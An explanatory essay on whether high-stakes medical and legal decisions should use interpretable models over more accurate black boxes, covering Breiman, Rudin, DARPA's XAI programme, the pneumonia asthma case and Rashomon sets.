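# Choosing an Explainable Model over a More Accurate One in Medical Diagnosis and Other High-Stakes Decisions

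## The choice between a simpler model and a higher-scoring one

Doctors and judges increasingly use predictive models, which are formulas or programs that use facts about a person to estimate something unknown, such as whether a patient has a disease. Some are short enough for a person to read and check. Others combine thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can follow them from start to finish. When a model nobody can follow scores higher on test data than a readable one, a hospital has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of understanding. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and what to do when it does.

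In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman used 699 breast cancer cases, each described by nine variables, to compare two classification methods he had helped to invent. A single decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, misclassified 5.9% of cases. A random forest, which grows perhaps 50 or 100 different trees on the same data and takes the majority vote, misclassified 2.9%. A doctor can trace a patient's path through one tree, but Breiman called doing the same for a hundred trees "a Herculean task".

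That is a difference of 30 wrong answers per thousand patients, which is a lot if it holds outside the data set. But the figures don't show which kind of error the forest avoids, or whether another readable model would have done better than this tree.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "disease" and "no disease". Its developers fit it to training data, past cases with known outcomes, and then measure its performance on test data, cases they kept out of the fitting. This matters because a flexible model can match its training cases almost perfectly, including chance patterns, and then do badly on new patients. For the breast cancer comparison, Breiman set aside a random tenth of the cases, fitted the tree and the forest to the rest, and counted errors on the tenth. He did this 100 times and averaged the results. All the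 cases came from one collection, though, so the result is weak evidence about patients elsewhere.

A useless model can also have a low error rate. In another of Breiman's data sets, 32 of 155 hepatitis patients died. A rule that predicts survival for everyone is wrong only 20.6% of the time, but it identifies nobody at risk. Clinicians therefore measure both sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the classifier clears. If the condition is death, this rule has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

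Most classifiers produce a risk between 0 and 1, and someone chooses the threshold above which a patient counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more patients who have the condition but also raises more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

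AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, whereas calibration measures whether the predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition. If a programmer halved every risk that model predicted, its AUC would stay the same, but patients with a predicted risk of 10% would really face a risk of about 20%. Checking calibration would reveal the error. A doctor who weighs a patient's risk against the harms of a treatment may care more about calibration than about a small gain in AUC.

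### The main types of model

Logistic regression multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the condition, the $x$'s are the patient's variables and the $b$'s are the weights that fit the training data best. Anyone can see which variables raise the predicted risk and by how much. The drawback is that, unless the developer adds extra terms, one more year of age shifts the left-hand side by the same amount at 30 as at 80. A generalized additive model (GAM) relaxes this constraint by replacing each weighted variable with a curve that can rise, fall or level off. A reader can inspect each curve as a plot.

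A decision tree has a question at each branch, such as "Is the patient over 65?", and a prediction at each end point. The classic method for building one is CART, which Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART chooses its questions one at a time and never searches for the best tree as a whole, which matters for the dispute below.

Tree ensembles combine the predictions of many decision trees. A random forest trains each tree on a slightly altered version of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each branch. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and their majority vote is right more often than a single tree. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time and fits each to the errors of the earlier ones.

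A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the millions. These networks dominate work on images and text, where the input is raw pixels or words, but not work on tabular data, where the input is named variables in columns. Most of the argument about giving up accuracy concerns tabular data.

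### What counts as interpretable

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it turns inputs into a prediction. A black-box model is one that a person cannot follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of interpretable models, writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors, in bail and parole decisions. Judging by its documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. Publishing a forest of a hundred decision trees would not make it interpretable, because it would still be too complicated to follow.

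A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. That method is often a second, simpler model that imitates the black box's predictions. Its fidelity, or how closely it matches what the black box computes, then also needs checking.

Rudin argues that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, because what helps a person follow a model varies by field. For tabular data, the useful property is often sparsity (having few terms), since people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. Sparsity makes no sense for photographs, because people can't learn anything from a handful of pixels. For images, she favours networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, much as a birdwatcher explains an identification by pointing to the head and then the feathers. In other fields, the right constraint may be a law of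 physics, or a requirement that predicted risk never falls as a particular variable rises.

Even a very long model can allow a short explanation of each decision. Rudin describes a lender whose rules contain hundreds of grounds for refusing a loan. Any one ground is enough, so each rejected applicant needs to see only the one that applied.

The inputs also have to make sense to the person receiving the explanation. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low. This explanation is brief but useless to an applicant who doesn't know what "character" measures. Similarly, a five-variable heart score could be interpretable to a cardiologist but not to her patient.

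### Decisions that depend on facts outside the data

A decision is context-sensitive when the right answer depends partly on facts about the case that the model does not receive. Treating a patient is often context-sensitive, while reading a handwritten digit is not, because everything relevant is in the image. Suppose a model estimates the risk of bleeding from age and blood results, and the doctor knows that the patient started a new medicine yesterday. The doctor needs to know whether the estimate already reflects the medicine through one of the blood results. If it does, raising the estimate would count the medicine twice, and if it doesn't, leaving the estimate unchanged would ignore the medicine.

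Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score used in the courts that doesn't account for how serious the current charge is. Judges have to combine the score and the charge themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. With a transparent model, they could see that the score leaves out the seriousness of the charge.

This practical argument for readable models doesn't depend on how accurate they are. But a published list of inputs would reveal the same omission, even for a model too complicated to follow. A readable formula also doesn't show how many points the missing fact deserves, so the judge still has to estimate that.

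### Whether accuracy and interpretability conflict

Researchers in explainable AI, the study of how to make model outputs understandable to their users, disagree about the hospital's choice. Some treat it as a real trade-off, others call the trade-off largely a myth, and a third group would keep the accurate model and explain it afterwards.

Breiman gave the trade-off an early and blunt statement. He called it the "Occam dilemma", after the old maxim that simpler is better: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He handed out grades. Single trees got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. His evidence included ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors than the CART tree on every one, though by very uneven margins. Five of them show the range:

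| Data set | Single tree, % wrong | Forest, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass types | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Fifteen years later, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built a research programme on the same premise. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability but cites no study to support this. It gives deep learning (neural networks with many layers) as an example of high accuracy with little explainability, and decision trees as the reverse.

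The day after DARPA published its call for proposals on explainable AI, the programme's manager, David Gunning, showed prospective bidders a chart of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The chart, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), plotted families of models with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. The programme aimed to find techniques that would make models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

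Rudin objects that the chart "was not generated by any data". Its axes have no units, and she doubts that any fair experiment would produce it. She argues that comparing the 1984 CART algorithm with a 2018 deep network wouldn't show that interpretable models are less accurate. She is right that the chart is not evidence of a trade-off, but Gunning had labelled the explainability axis "notional", so he wasn't presenting it as a measurement. DARPA's wording later softened. When Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019, they called it a "notional graph" and wrote that there "seems to be" a tension.

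Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth", by which she means that the two do not *necessarily* conflict. She writes that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful variables, once analysts have prepared the data properly. She saw this mainly when predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. But interpretable results helped her team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and fixing these improved performance significantly. The project's most accurate models were also sparse.

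Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, reported a similar result to Breiman in 2001: an interpretable scorecard there had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that the case was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that it is the norm for noisy problems, in which people with identical recorded facts can have different outcomes. Many different models then fit about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She also thinks Breiman defined simple models too narrowly. He had in mind linear models and CART trees, whereas she includes GAMs and trees that a modern computer has optimized as a whole, which was not feasible when CART was published in 1984.

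Breiman's figures partly fit her account. The forest gained most on letters and digits, where the right answer is seldom in doubt, and almost nothing on diabetes, where both models were wrong about a quarter of the time. The glass and hepatitis data fit it less well. On glass, the error rates were high, but the forest still won by more than eight points. On hepatitis, the forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression. Both data sets are small, and Breiman tested neither a GAM nor an optimized tree on them, so nobody can tell from his results whether a better simple model would have closed the gap.

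Much of the disagreement between Breiman and Rudin seems to come from comparing different models. Breiman compared the models that analysts of his day had. Rudin considers the best readable model that a skilled analyst could find, and she concedes that finding it can take heavy computation and expertise that many organizations lack. She also writes that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, which is informative, but it is the experience of one researcher who specializes in readable models. Both could be right about the same hospital, because an excellent scoring system might exist for its patients even if the only readable model available to it is poor.

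Keeping the accurate model and explaining it afterwards would avoid the choice. Breiman recommended an early form of this, "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", and tried it on the hepatitis data. In a logistic regression on all 19 variables, variables 7 and 11 appeared important, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone. He then scrambled one variable at a time in the forest's held-out cases and recorded how much the errors increased. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

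For Breiman this showed that an accurate black box can provide better information than a readable model. But he also ran a logistic regression on variable 12 alone, and its error rate was 15.7%. That was lower than the error rate of the regression on all 19 variables, and only about five more errors per 155 patients than the full forest made. He picked the variable using the same patients, which probably makes the result look a little better than it should. Still, the forest had led him to a one-variable model that any doctor could read. Rudin accepts using black boxes this way, to explore the data or as a benchmark, as long as they are not the end product.

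DARPA's research strategies included "model induction", which means probing any model as a black box to infer an approximate model that people can understand. This is appealing because the original model keeps all its accuracy. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary.

Reviewing other people's work in 2026, Rossberg and colleagues still described the existence of the trade-off as "contentious in the literature". They cite authors who hold that simplicity reduces accuracy, and others who answer that this seldom happens in practice, in large part because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability. In a small experiment on the measurement problem, they asked volunteers to rate how understandable each variable was in two data sets, one on telephone customers who switch provider and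 one on bodily signs of smoking. From the ten variables that a standard selection method ranked best, they kept the five that people understood most easily, and they report that the models still classified well. They have not yet tested the resulting explanations on users, and neither task has stakes as high as a diagnosis. However, the ratings do provide numbers for one part of what Gunning's chart showed only notionally.

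## The pneumonia study that set aside its most accurate model

The best-known case in which a team chose a readable model over a more accurate one comes from pneumonia research in the 1990s. Researchers in Pittsburgh had a neural network that predicted bad outcomes better than logistic regression did. One of them later wrote that the team judged the network too risky to use on patients because another of their models had linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Most people know the story from that later account. The project's own papers support parts of it but suggest that the team gave up less accuracy than the usual figures imply.

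### Which patients could safely stay at home

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project brought together doctors and computer scientists from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted to identify which patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) could safely be treated at home. Home treatment would save money and be more comfortable for patients with mild cases.

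The team wanted a readable model from the start. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that needs only a few key findings and is simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper. The team's program searched patient records for if-then rules. One rule predicted low risk for anyone younger than 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. A second program chose which rules to keep, and the researchers could set how much worse it was to label a patient who died as low-risk than to label a survivor as high-risk. When they treated the first error as 30 times worse, the rules labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those died. This matched the 1% death rate the project's clinicians had asked for, although the rules classified only 45% of all patients correctly.

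The records covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on these records, including rules, logistic regression and a neural network. It measured the death rate among the patients each model predicted would survive. The eight death rates stayed within one percentage point of each other, whether the models selected the safest 10% of patients or the safest 60%.

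A difference of one percentage point is large when the rates range from almost zero to about 3%. But the test set was too small to show a reliable difference between the models. The researchers estimated that showing a difference between logistic regression and one of the others would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the model and the threshold. They also listed as a drawback of the network that people would find it hard to inspect, or to modify using medical knowledge that the data lacked.

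### How far ahead the network was

The usually quoted AUCs, 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, come from a different set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained 11 models on up to 1,601 of these patients and tested them on the other 686. The models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock.

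The best model averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each. The team had trained these to predict related facts, such as the length of the hospital stay, alongside the main outcome. This technique is called multitask learning. Five of the 11 models show how much the comparison depends on which rival one picks:

| Model | AUC, 800 training patients | AUC, 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|
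| Multitask neural network | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| If-then rules | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Simple Bayes | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression got worse when it had twice as much data, which suggests a problem with the fitting. The researchers thought their variable selection might be the cause. A set of 35 if-then rules came within 0.012 of the best network, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the famous gap of 0.09 probably reflects one poor regression more than the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. On the 14,199 hospital patients, according to the later account, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02.

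### The asthma rule

That account comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the project and co-authored both comparisons. The paper reports that the rule-learning program learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than patients in general.

The pattern was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send patients with asthma home without that treatment.

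The team assumed that the network had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthma patients or removing the asthma variable. But they worried that it might contain other such patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

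This is good evidence that a model can score well on a test and still make a dangerous error. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that treated asthma as protective scored better for it. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the network was, because nobody tried the network on patients and none of the papers reports checking it for the asthma effect. The researchers could have checked without understanding the network, by changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" in the test records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell.

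The early papers don't fully document the story either. Ambrosino and colleagues did not print the asthma rule, and the 1997 comparison mentions neither the rule nor a decision to reject the network. In 2005 the team, which included Caruana, still recommended the most accurate model it could find and estimated that the network might save about $1.5 billion a year. The team could have rejected the network for one trial and still wanted better models, but the account of that decision comes from a participant writing about two decades later.

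It is also unclear whether the network's large lead and the asthma error occurred in the same data. Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma pattern in the records of the 14,199 hospital patients, where the network led by about 0.02. The 0.86 and 0.77 came from data in which some admissions to intensive care counted as bad outcomes, which could have weakened or reversed the pattern.

Treatment may not fully explain the low death rate. In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Findings on another illness are also consistent with other causes. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that, among intensive-care patients with severe sepsis, 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without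 asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain this gap, because all the patients were already there. But these are raw rates, and the groups may have differed in age or in how ill they were.

### Additive models that people can edit

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that they thought made the sacrifice unnecessary. They started from a GAM, which adds up one curve per variable:

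$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the probability of death, $g$ converts it to log-odds, $\beta_0$ is a baseline and $f_j$ is the curve for variable $j$. A GAM can't represent an effect that depends on a second variable. Cancer, for example, raised the risk most in the youngest pneumonia patients. A GA2M, a GAM with pairwise interactions, adds terms for selected pairs of variables:

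$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A reader can view each pair as a heat map, with one variable along each side and colour showing the risk.

The researchers fitted the curves with gradient boosting, restricting each small tree to one variable. Adding up all the trees that use age gives the age curve. They repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, using the variation between resamples to calculate error bars for each curve. The algorithm then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 variables by how well they accounted for the remaining errors, and added the best ones. The researchers used cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on held-out parts of the training data, to settle on ten pairs, so the final model had 56 terms. Microsoft, which later produced software for fitting such models, calls them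 explainable boosting machines.

Caruana and colleagues used the same 9,847 training patients and 4,352 test patients as the 1997 study. They also tried a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For this they had 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients and 3,956 variables. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
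|---|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA2M matched or beat the tree ensembles on both tasks. Its lead on pneumonia was small, and the researchers gave no results for a neural network, so the table doesn't show whether the GA2M would have matched the model that the 1990s team set aside. The logistic regression used age bands and other ranges that medical experts had drawn up by hand. When the researchers used the same ranges in the GA2M, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which suggests that most of its lead over logistic regression came from not being limited to those ranges.

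A doctor can work out a prediction by adding terms. This example uses an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C and assumes that the terms not listed cancel out. Caruana and colleagues give the baseline, the value for age, and a value of "a full point or more" for the fever. They show the asthma term only as a plot, so the −0.30 below is assumed.

| Term | Points | Running total | Predicted risk of death |
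|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 14% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.847 | 30% |
| Asthma (assumed) | −0.30 | −1.147 | 24% |

The last column shows the total $s$ as a probability, calculated with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For a patient under 50 with the same fever and no asthma, the age term is −0.27 instead of +0.35, and the risk is 19%.

The asthma term is as visible here as it was in the logistic regression, and an expert can repair it in two ways. The expert can delete it, which returns the 86-year-old's risk to 30%. Deleting a term does not raise or lower the predictions overall, because the researchers had shifted every curve to average zero across the training patients. The expert can also redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk. Changing it from −0.30 to +0.30 would make the patient's risk 37%.

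The data don't show how high to redraw it, though, because the records don't include people with asthma whom doctors sent home. The number has to come from medical judgement or other studies. The repaired model would also probably score slightly worse on the test set, because the test patients with asthma had received the usual intensive care.

Caruana warns in his slides that developers should keep the offending variable in the model during training and repair the model afterward. If they remove the asthma column first, related variables such as wheezing can absorb part of its effect, and developers can no longer see where the error is.

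The GA2M also lowered the predicted risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not recognized either pattern, even though it had built readable models on the same records. People can find errors in a readable model, but only if they examine the right term and question it.

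### How people can misread the curves

The GA2M's curves can be hard to interpret because a zero in the pneumonia records could stand for either a normal value or a missing one, as Cooper and colleagues had noted in 1997. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a zero, and nobody had a recorded value between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The GA2M still draws a curve across that range, so a doctor who looks up the risk at 80 beats will find an estimate based on no patients with that recorded heart rate. Patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for people who looked well.

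The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a dip after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They attribute the dip to overfitting, since the data contain very few people that old. These explanations are guesses, and the curve would look just as definite if they were wrong. Much of this detail disappeared when the researchers fitted a GAM with splines, which are smooth curves. The spline model was less accurate, so some of the detail is probably real, but doctors would form different pictures of ageing from the two models.

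A variable's curve can also change when a developer adds or removes other variables and refits the model, because the model divides an effect among correlated variables. Caruana and colleagues therefore warn against reading the curves as causal effects.

Pairwise terms also make a GA2M's single curves ambiguous, as Caruana describes in his slides. The model can contain both a curve for age and a heat map for age and cancer together. Subtracting an amount from the age curve and adding it back in the heat map changes no patient's prediction, just as $10x$ equals $5x + 5x$ or $100x - 90x$. The same model can therefore have many different age curves. The fitting method is designed to put as much as possible into the single curves, but this is a convention. Anyone who reads the age curve alone may therefore be misled. In one experiment, smoothing that curve made the dip after 100 seem to disappear,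 but the detail could have moved into the pairwise terms.

Even experts in these models can make mistakes when converting points into risk. For one patient in the readmission study, the six largest terms added up to slightly more than 1.5. Caruana and colleagues wrote that this tripled the odds of returning to hospital, but 1.5 points multiply the odds by about 4.5. The model had 4,456 terms, far too many to read through, so the researchers showed the six largest for each patient. This can help explain a single prediction, but it is a poor way to search the whole model for another rule like the one about asthma.

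### The wrong question about treatment

Behind the asthma error was a mismatch between what the models predicted and what the doctors needed to know. Write $D$ for whether a patient died under the care they received, and $D^{\text{home}}$ for whether the same patient would have died at home. The models estimated the first of these probabilities, but the admission decision depended on the second:

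$$P(D \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(D^{\text{home}} \mid x)$$

The two may be almost equal for a young patient with a mild infection, but they are far apart for a patient whom intensive care saved. Caruana points out that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

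The researchers had seen this problem in the 1990s. In their 1997 paper, they stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Patients with asthma may well be a counterexample. The 2005 estimate of savings relies on a similar assumption. The network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home. Only five of these had a dire outcome, the same number as among the 280 patients whom doctors treated at home. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

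Recent work shows that the problem is common. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in September 2025) points out that most prediction models are built from records in which some patients had already received the treatment under consideration. Developers usually include treatment as a variable, restrict the data to people on a certain treatment, or ignore treatment. The paper finds "causal blind spots" in all three approaches. The 1997 pneumonia models combined the second and third, since they covered only hospital patients and ignored how intensively each patient was treated.

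Checking a model's accuracy on new patients does not solve this. *From algorithms to action* (2024) argues that many published models in cancer research could harm patients when doctors use them to choose treatment, even though validation studies found them accurate. Neither the usual validation guidelines nor the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models guards against this harm. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) similarly concludes that models that follow patients over time can forecast very well under the care patients actually received and still fail to predict what a different treatment would do.

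Some harmful models keep looking accurate in use, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) discuss in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. If a model predicts that a group of patients will die whatever doctors do, and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patients die and the prediction looks correct. The asthma error would have been easier to detect, because deaths among patients sent home would have contradicted the model's low risk estimates.

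A readable model can have the same fault. The team caught the asthma error because it contradicted what doctors knew. If intensive care had only reduced asthma patients' risk from very high to slightly above average, the model would have given asthma a positive weight, and probably nobody would have questioned it. The model would still have underestimated the danger of sending those patients home.

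The remedies try to supply the missing information about other treatments, and each has a drawback. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes withholding the treatment a model recommends from a group of patients, so that later models can learn from their outcomes. For asthma, this would mean knowingly denying patients effective care. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) instead builds estimates of treatment effects into the risk model, such as the effect of lowering blood pressure or cholesterol, so its predictions are only as good as those estimates. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to patients under different treatment, in a case study of neurological prognosis. That helps where an experiment would be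 unethical, but it makes the experts' opinions part of the data.

In 1997 the Pittsburgh team proposed a more direct test, which was to randomly give the model's predictions to some clinicians and not others, then compare how their patients did. In the same year Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used the 14,199 hospital patients to derive a simple rule that sorts people into five classes of risk. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues cited a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which clinicians saw the output of a model that predicted deaths. Those clinicians used fewer hospital resources, and their patients' well-being did not suffer. It took a trial with real patients to show that a model that predicts deaths under usual care can still be useful when doctors make the final decision.

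## Why a simple model can match a complex one, and how to find it

On the pneumonia records, some readable models matched the complex ones or came close. Rudin and several colleagues have tried to explain mathematically why such results are common on tabular data. Their explanation also suggests when a hospital should not expect such a result. But it doesn't produce the simple model, and finding one is a hard computing problem.

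### The set of nearly best models

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and readability trade off when none of the accurate candidate models for a task is readable, and the size of the trade-off is the accuracy lost by insisting on a readable one. So it matters how many accurate models there are and how much they differ.

Breiman noticed in 2001 that many data sets have a multitude of different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into a definition. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error on the training data is within a margin $\theta$ of the best:

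$$\hat R_{set}(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, $\hat L(f)$ is the average error of model $f$, and $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of patients and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to the set.

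In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven kinds of model, including boosted trees, an eight-layer neural network and logistic regression, on loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. Average test accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%, and each model's accuracy varied by about two points between test sets. A readable additive model had the highest average. FICO had released the data for a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

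### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova and colleagues' argument starts with a complex class of models that contains a simpler class. The complex class might be all linear models, with any weights at all, and the simpler one might be scoring systems, which use a few whole-number weights. The argument needs two assumptions. One is that every good complex model has a simple neighbour, meaning a simple model at most a distance $\delta$ away, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. The other is that models with similar outputs have similar errors. Formally, for some constant $K$ and every case $z$, the losses of two models satisfy

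$$|l(f_1,z)-l(f_2,z)|\le K\,\lVert f_1-f_2\rVert$$

All the models within $\delta$ of a good complex model form a ball around it, and this ball must contain a simple model. If the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, that simple model is nearly as accurate as the best complex one. Balls that don't overlap contain different simple models, so the set holds at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls that fit inside it. A larger set has room for more of these balls.

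Much of the work here is done by the assumption about neighbours. Apply it to the single best complex model $\hat f$, and it gives a simple model $f_1$ with

$$\hat L(f_1)\le\hat L(\hat f)+K\delta$$

This holds even if there are few other good models. The main uncertainty is how small $\delta$ can be when the simple model must be short enough for a doctor to read.

Semenova and colleagues list results from approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well one kind of function can approximate another. A model with only ten different outputs can approximate any risk function between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, but the groups of patients who get each output may have very complicated boundaries. If the analyst fixes the groups in advance, the guaranteed error shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of groups and $d$ the number of variables. With ten variables, halving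 the guaranteed error takes 1,024 times as many groups. These are worst cases, and real diseases probably have simpler risk patterns, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

An idealized calculation shows why the size of the set of good models could still matter. Suppose the complex class has 100,000 models and the simple class is a random sample of them. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 gives a 99% chance that the best simple model does about as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, the same chance requires a sample of 5,156. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody picks simple models at random and that analysts usually can't verify the theorem's conditions on real data.

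They advise running several standard methods first. If very different methods score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large, which suggests that a good simple model exists and that the harder search for a readable one is worthwhile. Similar scores could also mean that every method missed the same pattern.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that so many data sets have large Rashomon sets because of noise. Noise here means randomness in the outcome that the recorded variables can't predict.

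If a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the variance of the score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong about 26% of patients, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. A score from a limited number of patients is then a less reliable guide to how the model will do on others. Flexible models also fit more chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees, where a larger share of the models are close to the best. The analyst may well find an even simpler model in that class that works well enough.

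The researchers proved parts of this chain under particular assumptions and tested others on data. When they added noise to four real data sets, cross-validation chose shallower trees. On 19 data sets, simpler classes had larger Rashomon ratios. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because a model counts as "good" if it is close to the best model *in the simple class*, and that class could be poor. The evidence that the simple class can compete comes from cross-validation, which depends on how many patients the analyst has.

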